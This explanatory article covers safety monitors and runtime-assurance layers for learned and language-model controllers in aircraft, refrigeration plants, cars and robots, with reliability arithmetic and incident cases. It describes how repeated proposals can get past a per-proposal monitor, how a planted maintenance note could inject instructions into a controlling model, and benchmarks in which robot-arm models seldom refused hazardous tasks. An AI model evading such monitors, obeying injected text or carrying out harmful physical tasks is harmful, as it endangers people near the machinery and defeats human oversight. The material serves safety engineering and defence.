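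AI pilots that learned air combat through billions of simulations have flown the X-62A since late 2022 in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the first flights, but some differences from the simulations. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the AI pilots completed 21 missions before the first dogfights. In September 2023, they flew against a human-piloted F-16 and came within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles per hour. By then, the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. DefenseScoop (2024) gives both figures.

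Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could disconnect the learned pilot at any time. Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft also had other fail-safes, and DARPA said it never violated human norms for safe flight (Breaking Defense, 2024). This is a good record for aggressive flying, but the final protection included two alert experts, and a later product may not have them.

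The flights by Singletary and colleagues had the opposite arrangement, with an automatic filter supervising a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a learned controller with a barrier filter, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The simulation stopped whenever the aircraft violated the learned controller's operating limits, and the researchers had to tune the filter to keep the aircraft within those limits during an evasive manoeuvre.

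### Caution, repeated switching and the fallback

Every layer reduces performance somewhat, because it has to allow for errors in its model and for the time a recovery takes. Jäger's robot used only 0.7 metres of its permitted 1 metre once the look-ahead was long enough to be safe. The filter on the X-62A began intervening well above the altitude floor, where the pilot could still have flown freely. A commercial operator who loses production to needless interventions may be tempted to loosen the limits or switch the layer off.

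A second drawback is repeated switching. If a monitor stops the refrigeration compressor at 15.5 bar and hands control back as soon as the pressure drops below that level, the learned controller may command full load again within seconds. The usual remedy is a separate, safer threshold for handing control back. On Nesti's pendulum, the fallback took over when xᵀPx reached 1 and kept control until that value fell below 0.1.

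This slows the switching but does not always stop it. If the refrigeration monitor waited for the pressure to fall to 14.5 bar, the fall would take 5 minutes and the rise back would take 3 minutes and 20 seconds, so a learned controller that always requested full load would cause about seven stops an hour. The barrier filter would settle at a steady load just above 0.4. The average load is nearly the same in both cases, but the filter avoids the compressor wear caused by repeated stops.

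Filters can oscillate too. When the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the X-62A bobbed gently as control shifted between the pilot and the fallback. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the motion by making the fallback take over more firmly, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control.

The fallback can take more work to develop than the monitor. Jäger and colleagues considered 24 versions of their fallback, and each took about 100 minutes of computing to analyse, although the calculation tracked only the robot's heading and its distance from its path. The refrigeration plant has an easy fallback, because stopping the compressor lowers the pressure and well-insulated cold rooms warm up slowly. A car can brake, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard, and an aircraft's fallback has to be able to fly it because it can't stop in the air.

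## What a deterministic safety layer can guarantee

A safety layer can greatly reduce the testing that a learned controller needs. Suppose the controller in the illustrative refrigeration plant requests something dangerous at most once per 1,000 hours, and the layer fails to stop one such request in 10,000. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, the plant reaches 16 bar at a rate of

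10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

which is the plant's target. By the rule of three, about 3,000 hours without a dangerous request support the first figure with 95% confidence. That is four months at one plant. Without the layer, the engineer would need 30 million hours.

The figure for the layer's own failure rate also needs evidence. Testing alone would require the layer to handle 30,000 dangerous requests without a failure, but engineers can feed it these requests on a test bench. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider it feasible to demonstrate failure rates down to about one in 10,000 demands by random testing, provided that the tests include each kind of demand in the same proportion as in service. Their rule for combining two such results is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An engineer who is 95% sure of each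 figure can be at least 90% sure of the product.

Someone also has to notice quickly if the layer breaks. Dangerous requests arrive almost nine times a year in this example, so if the PLC that runs the layer stops working, the next one will probably get through within a couple of months. Because the layer acts more than once a year, its rating under IEC 61508 would depend on its dangerous failures per hour.

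### Shared causes

Now suppose that 1% of the dangerous requests come from a sensor fault that also blinds the layer. For example, the pressure sensor might stick at 14 bar. The learned controller sees room for more load, and a barrier filter that reads the same sensor calculates a margin of 2 bar and permits full load. These failures alone occur at a rate of

0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ per hour

which is a hundred times the target. Better logic in the layer would not help, because full load is the right answer at 14 bar.

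The 3,000-hour test would almost certainly miss the problem, since it would contain 0.03 such faults on average. Engineers therefore have to examine the design for shared parts, such as sensors, power supplies and the software that cleans up raw readings. Littlewood and Rushby mention an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008. Airbus uses diverse software in its flight controls, but the software that filtered spikes out of one kind of sensor reading had no diverse backup, and its algorithm was poor.

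Two protective systems can also fail together without sharing any parts, because both find the same situations difficult. Suppose 1% of demands come on hot afternoons with a stopped fan, and each system fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each then fails once in 1,000 demands. Multiplying the two figures gives one joint failure in a million demands, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. The general formula is

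P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average failure probabilities, θ₁ and θ₂ are the probabilities for each particular kind of demand, and the covariance measures how far the two systems struggle with the same kinds. Engineers seldom know the covariance.

### When a better controller makes the system less safe

The safety layer's failure rate depends on which dangerous requests the controller sends it, and retraining the controller changes those requests. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, demonstrated this with a simulated car. They saved a reinforcement-learning driver at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios in city traffic. When a version crashed, they replayed the trip with a conventional monitor that used a laser scanner and could brake during the last two seconds before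 the crash. The table compares the second version with the fifth.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km, driver alone | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. Most of the crashes that further training removed were ones the monitor could have prevented anyway. An engineer who measured how well the monitor worked with the second version, and assumed it would work equally well with the fifth, would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate with the monitor by 39% on average.

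These drivers crashed every few kilometres, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to real cars. But one counterexample is enough to show that a safety layer's measured failure rate can change when the controller is retrained. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must reassess the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller, which is far more work than testing them separately.

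### A layer that may be perfect

A layer without design faults would stop every dangerous request, whichever controller sent it. A very simple layer that engineers have checked by formal proof may well have no faults, though nobody can be certain of this. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect" and show how to use that possibility in a calculation.

The work began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, so its assessors required only that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. Let p be the probability that the main system fails on a demand, and q the probability that the simple one contains a design fault. The argument has three steps:

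1. Protection fails only if both systems fail on the same demand.
2. The simple system can fail only if it contains a fault. (Engineers account for hardware breakdowns separately.)
3. In the worst case, a faulty simple system fails every time the main one does. The probability that both fail is therefore at most p × q.

Multiplication is valid here because q is the same for every demand. A difficult demand makes the main system more likely to fail, but it does not make the simple system more likely to contain a fault.

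The calculation still needs one kind of independence, in the minds of the people who estimate p and q. If the main system fails a test because its developers misunderstood the reactor, assessors have reason to doubt the simple system too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term C, which gives a limit of

C + p × q

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, a limit that British civil nuclear guidance recommends for common causes. With p at 10⁻³ and q at 10⁻², the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. Reducing p and q to 10⁻⁴ each would cut their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

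For a controller that runs continuously under a monitor, the limit becomes a rate, M + F × q, where F is the rate of dangerous requests and M is the rate of failures through shared parts. In the refrigeration plant, F is 10⁻³ per hour, and the stuck sensor makes M 10⁻⁵ per hour. Even without the stuck sensor, the plant needs q to be 10⁻⁴, the most optimistic value in the range that Littlewood and Rushby find credible. If q were 10⁻³, the controller could make only one dangerous request per 10,000 hours, and the engineer would need 30,000 hours of testing to show that it met this limit.

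A q of 10⁻⁴ means a 99.99% chance that the layer's design never fails and a 0.01% chance that it may fail every time, rather than one failure per 10,000 demands. A thousand plants with the same layer would therefore either all be free of design faults or all have the same one.

A safety monitor can have perfect logic and still check the wrong quantity. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were recovering from a series of stalls when their flight displays went blank. A monitor had treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, and the aircraft automatically reset the data system. The roll rates were real, and the monitor had worked exactly as its designers specified. An unnecessary compressor stop in a cold store would do much less harm, so a refrigeration engineer can tolerate more false alarms.

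### Controllers that keep trying

Some controllers generate many possible commands and submit them until the monitor accepts one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show how this can defeat a monitor that judges each proposal separately. Suppose the monitor wrongly admits 5% of unsafe proposals, and its errors are independent. If the controller submits k unsafe proposals, the probability that the monitor admits at least one is

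1 − 0.95ᵏ

If a monitor has a 0.05 chance of wrongly accepting each unsafe proposal, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 0.40 for ten proposals and 0.92 for fifty. This holds even if the controller does not search for proposals that evade the monitor. If the errors are not independent, the chance for ten proposals could be anywhere from 0.05, if the monitor wrongly accepts either all of them or none, to 0.50, if it never wrongly accepts more than one. A similar problem arises in Luo's cooling controller, which screens 100,000 candidates using imperfect predictions and picks the best of those that pass.

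The remedy is to calculate the full set of admissible commands before examining any proposal. The relevant probability is then the probability that this set contains an unsafe command. If it is 5%, it stays at 5% however many commands the controller proposes. A barrier filter already works this way. At 15.8 bar, the refrigeration plant's filter admits loads from 0 to 0.52, so it would not admit a load of 0.9 however many times the controller requested it.

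Wan and colleagues prove that no weaker condition is enough if the limit on unsafe proposals must hold for every possible controller, because for any unsafe command in the set, some controller would pick it. Engineers who meet the condition can retrain or replace the controller without a new safety argument, provided that the fallback is safe and the controller cannot send commands to the machinery without passing the check. A rule that waives the check whenever the controller reports high confidence would violate the second requirement.

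Wan and colleagues' limit covers the worst possible controller, so no change of controller can exceed it. Retraining made the monitor in the simulated-car experiment less effective because its 57% or 76% was only an average over the crashes that a particular driver caused.

If the check is a fixed calculation with no randomness, the probability of an accident over a given period is at most

Γ + η

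where Γ is the probability that the plant's true state ever falls outside the range estimated from the sensors, and η is the probability that the safety argument made at design time fails. The refrigeration plant's target allows about 9 × 10⁻⁴ a year for the two together. Γ is easy to underestimate. If an engineer calculates separate 95% ranges for 13 quantities with independent errors, all 13 true values lie within their ranges only 51% of the time.

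### States that look the same

No monitor can make up for information that the sensors do not provide. Suppose the refrigeration plant has no sensor on its condenser fans. At 15 bar, the filter can allow full load if every fan is running, but only 0.8 of full load if one has stopped. Just after a fan stops, the pressure reading is the same as if every fan were running. A monitor that allows full load 99% of the time when the fans are running will also allow it 99% of the time when one has just stopped.

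Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. When an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another, a monitor can err by refusing it in the safe state or allowing it in the unsafe one. If the sensors cannot distinguish the two states at all, the probabilities of these two errors add up to at least 100%. If the sensors can partly distinguish them, that minimum falls by the degree to which they can, measured from 0% (identical readings) to 100% (fully distinguishable). At 90%, the error probabilities still add up to at least 10%. The limit applies to every possible monitor, including a learned one.

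An engineer who wants to rule out the unsafe action has three choices:

- Design the plant so that the dangerous state cannot occur, for example by making the condenser large enough to cope with a stopped fan.
- Allow only actions that are safe in both states, which means a maximum load of 0.8 at 15 bar.
- Switch to the fallback when no action is safe in both.

A current sensor on each fan motor would let the filter allow full load again whenever all the fans were running. This kind of design stays safe by assuming the worst about whatever the sensors can't determine, so better sensors improve its performance.

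### Monitors that need learned perception

A car's safety layer must detect pedestrians, which no conventional program can do reliably from a camera image. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two ways of making such systems safe. One minimises trust in the learned parts by surrounding them with simpler, conventional guards. The other tries to assure the learned parts themselves through careful training, testing and analysis. They prefer guards but accept that many systems need both.

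Guards alone can keep a drone inside a fixed block of airspace, because conventional navigation locates it and a conventional autopilot can turn it back at the boundary. A guard in a car can use ordinary physics to check whether a manoeuvre would hit anything, but it usually relies on learned perception to locate surrounding objects. If perception misses a pedestrian, the guard will permit a path through that person. Robots that work among people have the same problem, but a fixed boundary is enough for a robot in a fenced area.

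Emergency braking based on conventional radar processing avoids learned perception but covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at intersections. Hard braking can also cause accidents.

A second perception system, trained on different data, should catch some of the first one's mistakes. But engineers cannot multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both systems will miss, because some scenes are hard for both.

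Bloomfield and Rushby would still include the second system, in a lesser role. They take the idea from nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. Shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and the limitation system makes them rare.

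In a car, the main learned system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A second learned system with a simpler task might detect only an obstruction and change lanes. Without the second system, the conventional emergency brake would stop the car abruptly. This design lets engineers make a strong claim about the hazards the brake can handle. They depend on learned perception for the other hazards, and the best evidence of its reliability is still an operating record such as Waymo's.

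Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several conventional backups, each for a narrow set of conditions. One might use radar and braking in dense traffic, and another might look further ahead on motorways and control the speed. This would make interventions less crude, but the car would need a trustworthy way to recognise which conditions it was in.

### Three kinds of monitor and a human fallback

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, describes three kinds of monitor for AI components.

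| Monitor | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions and inputs are within the operating domain | A condition such as "good enough light" is hard to define for a computer, and novelty detectors depend on the training data |
| Health | Signs of uncertainty inside the AI component | The confidence score usually comes from the component itself and is not a probability of being right |
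| Behaviour | Whether outputs stay within safe limits | Nobody can list every wrong output of a complex component, and tight limits remove much of its benefit |

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested a similar set of monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026). They treat the different kinds of monitor as complementary because no single kind covers every threat to such a network. One reason is that a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one, so detecting novelty is not the same as detecting error.

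When a monitor raises an alarm, something has to take over. Engineers usually choose AI for work that conventional software cannot do, so Adelard expects that there will often be no conventional fallback and that control will pass to a person. Relying on a person greatly weakens the guarantee. If a dangerous request occurs every 1,000 hours and the person fails to respond to one alarm in ten, which is HSE's typical figure, even a perfect monitor would leave a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, a thousand times the refrigeration plant's target. At HSE's best figure of one failure in a hundred, the rate would still be a hundred times the target. People who supervise a reliable machine also tend to become less attentive.

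Adelard considers the problem much easier when the output is simple enough to limit. Software can cap a value, and a mechanical stop can prevent a valve from opening too far. If every combination of permitted outputs is safe, nobody has to work out whether the AI component produced the right one. But a random number generator with the same limits would be equally safe, so the owner still has to show that the AI component does the job better than conventional control.

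### Plants with direct measurements

Pressure and temperature limits suit a deterministic layer well because ordinary instruments measure the dangerous quantity directly. Dario and colleagues note that conventional monitors are effective where engineers can measure the system's state and define the hazard precisely. The refrigeration plant's fallback, stopping the compressor, also works without human action.

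Direct measurement also makes it easier to remove shared causes of failure. Nuclear protection systems often use separate channels for physically different quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. In a condenser, the temperature at which the refrigerant condenses rises with its pressure, so a thermometer can give a second warning that does not depend on a pressure sensor.

A separate high-pressure switch would largely solve the refrigeration plant's problem with the stuck sensor. The sensor fault and the layer's other failures together let the pressure reach the switch at a rate of

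10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

or about once in 11 years. If the switch fails on one demand in 1,000, the plant reaches 16 bar at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, a tenth of the target. A switch that failed once in 100 demands would just miss the target, at 1.01 × 10⁻⁷.

The pressure switch must have its own connection to the condenser and its own means of stopping the compressor. If the safety layer and the pressure switch cut the power through the same contactor (a heavy-duty electrical switch) and its contacts weld together, neither can stop the compressor. A contactor that welded shut on one dangerous request in 10,000 would use up the whole target by itself. A second contactor in series, controlled directly by the pressure switch, could still stop the compressor if the first had welded shut.

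## Language models and other generative components in control

A safety layer that calculates its permitted commands in advance works the same way with any controller, so it can also guard against a language model's mistakes. But language models can affect machinery by several routes, some of which bypass the point where such a layer would sit. The table separates four uses of generative components (models that produce text, code, images or movements).

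| Use | Path from output to machinery | Where a check can go |
|---|---|---|
| Advising operators | Text on a screen, then a person's action | In software before the advice appears, and in the plant's usual limits on what an operator can enter |
| Choosing setpoints | A number in a line of text, which software extracts and sends to a PLC | In the PLC |
| Writing control code | A program that engineers load into a PLC, where it runs without the model | Before loading |
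| Moving a robot from images and instructions | A stream of movement commands to the motors | In the motor controllers, and in separate equipment that detects people |

### Sources of error

A language model gives every possible next piece of text (a token) a score z, and a program then draws one token at random. The probability of token i is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. Suppose a language model controls the illustrative refrigeration plant, and a safe load of 0.4 always scores 10 points higher than a dangerous load of 0.9. With only these two options and T = 1, the model outputs 0.9 about once in 22,000 decisions, or five times a year. At T = 0.5, it does so about once in 4,600 years. But if the model wrongly gives 0.9 the higher score, a low temperature makes it choose 0.9 almost every time. Lowering the temperature removes random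 slips and leaves the design faults.

Language models also invent plausible values. In a plant, a model might fill in a missing pressure reading with 13.8 bar, which would pass a range check. Zheng and colleagues want every value that passes from a model to conventional software to carry its units, time, source and uncertainty, and they want the model to be allowed to answer "unknown". For a pressure, it is simpler to have the software always read the sensor directly.

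Response time varies with the load on the supplier's computers and with how long the model reasons before it answers. On the hot afternoon in the earlier examples, the refrigeration plant's pressure rises by 0.3 bar a minute at full load, so an answer that arrives two minutes late reduces the margin by 0.6 bar. The PLC therefore needs a deadline, after which it switches to the fallback. The model may well reason for longer in unusual situations, which would delay its answers when the plant can least tolerate it.

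A language model that reads maintenance notes or alarm labels receives them in the same form as its instructions, so an attacker who can edit a note could tell the model to treat 17 bar as normal. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak benchmark tests a related weakness by disguising harmful requests to robots as ordinary ones. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). That is a good score, but the benchmark is a fixed list and an attacker can keep trying. A pressure limit in the PLC isn't vulnerable to this kind of attack because it doesn't read text.

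Lastly, the supplier may change the model. A newer version is usually better on average, but the test results and failure-free hours come from the old one. The simulated-car experiment by Terrosi and colleagues also showed that a better controller can make an unchanged monitor less effective. To avoid such changes, a plant owner can use a fixed version for as long as the supplier offers it, or run a downloadable model on the plant's own computers.

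### Advice and setpoints

A language model that advises operators can also generate explanations for its recommendations. These help when the advice is right, but a convincing explanation may make the operator less likely to notice bad advice. Software can test each recommendation in a plant simulator before the operator sees it, so that the operator is not the only check.

A language model that chooses setpoints is part of the live control loop. Software writes the latest readings into a prompt, the model returns a line such as "load 0.55", and the software extracts the number and passes it on. Lei Song and colleagues tried this in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4 on a simulated building. At each step, GPT-4 received a short description of the task, a few example decisions and the current readings. It performed about as well as controllers trained by reinforcement learning, with far less data about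 the building. The simulator scored energy use and comfort, so failures wasted energy or made a room uncomfortable but were not dangerous.

Later projects follow the same pattern. In DARLIN, cited in *ThermoLLM* (2026), Google's Gemini chooses the cooling setpoints for a simulated five-zone office in 15 climate zones. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) instead fine-tunes a reasoning model to control the airflow to several zones.

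Such a model is harder to check in one respect than Luo's cooling controller, whose predictions software could compare with limits. When a language model returns only a load, the software has no prediction to compare, so the safety layer has to predict the pressure itself. Official guidance advises against using language models for safety decisions at all.

### Control code that engineers check before it runs

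A language model can also write the program the PLC runs. An engineer describes the task, the model writes the code, and a compiler checks that it follows the rules of the programming language. A formal checker then searches every state the program can reach for one that breaks a stated property. If it finds one, the model receives the counterexample and revises the code.

For the refrigeration plant, the property might be that the program never outputs a load above 0.4 when the measured pressure exceeds 15 bar. A program proved to have this property could still allow full load when a broken sensor reads zero, because the property concerns only the measured pressure. Somebody has to think of the broken sensor and write a second property to cover it.

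In 2024, Mohamad Fakih and colleagues tested this approach in LLM4PLC, which combines language models with grammar checkers, compilers and a formal checker. It raised the rate of successful code generation from 47% to 72%. Failed attempts wasted time but endangered nobody, because no machine was running the code.

In 2025, Heiko Koziolek and colleagues at the equipment maker ABB reported results for Spec2Control, which turns written plant descriptions into graphical control logic. On 65 test cases from 10 descriptions, it produced 98.6% of the correct connections between control blocks. This saves a lot of work, but about one connection in 70 was missing or wrong. An error affecting a display value also counts the same in this average as one affecting an interlock.

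Language models also write code for robots. CaP-Agent0 writes robot programs from low-level building blocks, and it matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks (The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*). Anthropic connected its Claude Opus 4.7 model to a robot dog and ran three trials on most of the tasks. The model was at least ten times faster on every task that at least one human team had completed in an earlier experiment. A researcher approved its commands before they reached the motors, but at that speed a reviewer may slow the system down or stop reading closely.

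Code that a language model writes and engineers check once, before use, poses a different assurance problem from a model running in the control loop. The finished program does not sample tokens at random, wait for a remote computer or take maintenance notes as input, and the model's supplier cannot change it. Engineers can read it, test it and sometimes prove properties of it, and their results stay valid until someone changes the program or the equipment around it.

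A model in the control loop that makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 decisions will make about ten such errors a year in the refrigeration plant. If the model is instead used to write programs, and one in 10,000 is dangerous, it will probably never write a dangerous one for this plant. If it does, and the checks miss the fault, the program will fail whenever the triggering condition occurs, in every plant that uses the program.

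How often the checks miss a fault is not the same as how often an accepted program is faulty. Let f be the fraction of generated programs with a dangerous fault and m the fraction of those that pass the checks. If every sound program passes, and the model keeps writing until a program is accepted, the fraction of accepted programs with a dangerous fault is

fm / (fm + 1 − f)

With f at 30% and m at 1%, this is about 0.4%. If the task is so hard that 99% of the programs are faulty, about half of those that pass the same checks would be faulty. Engineers should therefore be suspicious of a program that passed on the hundredth attempt, for much the same reason that repeated proposals can defeat a monitor.

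These advantages depend on finishing the checks before the code runs. If an agent writes a few lines, runs them on a machine and uses the result to write more, the model is in the control loop, even though its output is code.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. In some systems, one model plans and another component moves the joints, which gives engineers a place to limit speed and force. Google DeepMind (2025) designed a planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER, so that engineers could connect it to their existing low-level controllers. Anthropic found that general-purpose language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

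Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models, acting as coding agents, wrote and ran programs to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera. Each model practised ten tasks five times each, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model also walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt without moving a package. Loading a dishwasher was much harder. All the models together ended their 90 attempts with five dishes in the rack, and no model ended with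 any laundry in the washing machine.

A failure in this test meant that the scene did not end in the required state. To succeed at making coffee, for instance, a model had to pour at least 150 ml of water through the filter and spill no more than 5%. Pouring 140 ml and emptying the kettle over the floor would both count as failures, although only the second could scald someone. Most of the criteria also don't cover how the robot reached the final state, so a robot that swung its arm through a place where a person might stand would still succeed if it then put the box on the right shelf. The 39 failures are therefore weak evidence of how safe or dangerous the robot's behavior was.

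Results on real robots are lower but rising quickly. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, attempting each 30 times. The average success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The new model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that people labelled the failed grasps and collisions. Collision counts would be more useful to a safety engineer than the success rate.

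Google DeepMind's trial with Mercedes-Benz is the closest of these to industrial use. Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. The model announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) controlled the robot's arms and hands, while a second model kept track of the job. The robot worked at car plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, and succeeded 96% of the time.

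*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, their length or the pace of the line. If the 96% came from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could be from about 80% to 99.9%, at 95% confidence. With 240 successes in 250, the range would be 93% to 98%.

In most failures, the robot presumably dropped, missed or misplaced a bracket, which would delay production without hurting anyone. If the robot handled one bracket a minute, a 4% failure rate would mean 2.4 failures an hour. Keeping injuries below 10⁻⁷ per hour would then require that fewer than one failure in 24 million injure someone. Speed and force limits, fences, and sensors that stop the robot when a person approaches could establish that, but no plausible improvement in the success rate would. These measures would also help prevent injuries during successful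 attempts.

A model's refusals of dangerous instructions are no substitute for such limits. In the RoboHarm benchmark, three AI models controlled real robot arms in 300 trials of five deliberately hazardous tasks. They explicitly refused only 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task (Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*).

### Measuring rare errors in language models

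Without a safety layer, the refrigeration plant's target allows a dangerous failure in only about 8 × 10⁻⁹ of decisions. Ordinary tests of language models use hundreds or thousands of questions, which is far too few to measure a rate this low. Researchers have recently found ways to measure much rarer errors than these tests can.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied three small models that almost always solve school maths problems. Five nines means 99.999% accuracy, or one error in 100,000. The team took up to nine problems, varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each, and used the majority answer from several attempts at each version.

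The failures were heavily concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures came from versions with the fraction 2/7. In one of them, the model multiplied 84 by 2/7 and got 12 instead of 24. In the leading examples for the other two models, a single input value accounted for 86% and 81% of failures. Taking a majority vote among more attempts removed random slips, and the remaining errors were even more concentrated. Asking a language model for a setpoint five times and taking the most common answer therefore gives little protection against this kind of fault.

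Failures are also easier to measure when they are concentrated in a few values. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find the values that cause failures, then importance sampling to correct for sampling them more often. In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs to reach the same precision. The ratio was usually between 1 and 20, and it was close to 1 for a problem on which one model's errors were common and widely spread.

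They gave every input value the same probability, but in a plant some values occur more often than others. If a language model tended to misread a pressure of 14.7 bar, its failure rate in service would depend on how much time the plant spent at that pressure, which would change with the weather.

A different approach makes the model itself worse. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with two versions of a model, one from before and one from after training that made a particular failure rarer. At each token, they calculate how the training changed the probabilities, then reverse that change and exaggerate it:

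log p_α = log p_before + α (log p_before − log p_after) + constant

Setting α = −1 gives the trained model, and α = 0 gives the earlier one. Larger values of α make the failure more common. In the main example, a model had to write code that compares two passwords without revealing anything through its running time. At α = 4.5, it failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts, or 12%.

The method then works back to the trained model. The token probabilities of those 124 failures reveal how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, and ALE assumes that it keeps changing at that pace. If the logarithm fell by 1.7 for each step in α, the failure rate at α = −1 would be

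0.12 × e^(−1.7 × 5.5) ≈ 10⁻⁵

A slope only 10% smaller would give 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, so a small error in the slope causes a large error in the estimate. ALE still came within a factor of three of direct counts in 37 of 41 cases, for failure rates down to about 10⁻⁵. Its worst estimate was about one-eighth of the direct count, which was itself based on only eight failures. Each batch needed only about 1,000 labelled outputs, plus a less demanding search of unlabelled ones to choose α.

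A rate of 10⁻⁵ per decision would still mean about one dangerous decision a year in the refrigeration plant, 1,200 times the target. But with the safety layer described earlier, the controller may make one dangerous request per 1,000 hours, or about 8 × 10⁻⁵ per decision, which is within ALE's range.

Applying ALE to a real controller would still be difficult. Reichherzer and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model on fixed prompts and short pieces of code, whereas a controller's prompt changes with every set of readings. ALE also requires the complete token probabilities from both versions of the model, which customers who rent a model over the internet usually cannot get.

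In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate rates as low as the plant would need without a layer. They adjust a model's parameters to make a chosen event more common, then use importance sampling to recover its original probability. They checked their estimates against known probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ in a model with 120 million parameters, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The true rate could therefore be above 10⁻⁷ even when the estimate is 8 × 10⁻⁹. Their largest model had 2.6 billion parameters, and each estimate applies to one fixed input.

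An owner with enough money and a trustworthy simulator could still test the model by brute force. By the rule of three, the plant without a safety layer needs 3.6 × 10⁸ decisions without a dangerous failure. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If each decision used 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the test would cost about $10 million, and the owner would have to repeat it whenever the model changed.

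## Incident investigations and legal responsibility

Accident investigators start from one failure and work out why the safeguards did not stop it. A single case cannot establish how often a system would fail, which is what tests and proofs are meant to do, but it can expose weaknesses that nobody had thought to test. The best-documented cases involve cars.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph with a human operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

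The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns |
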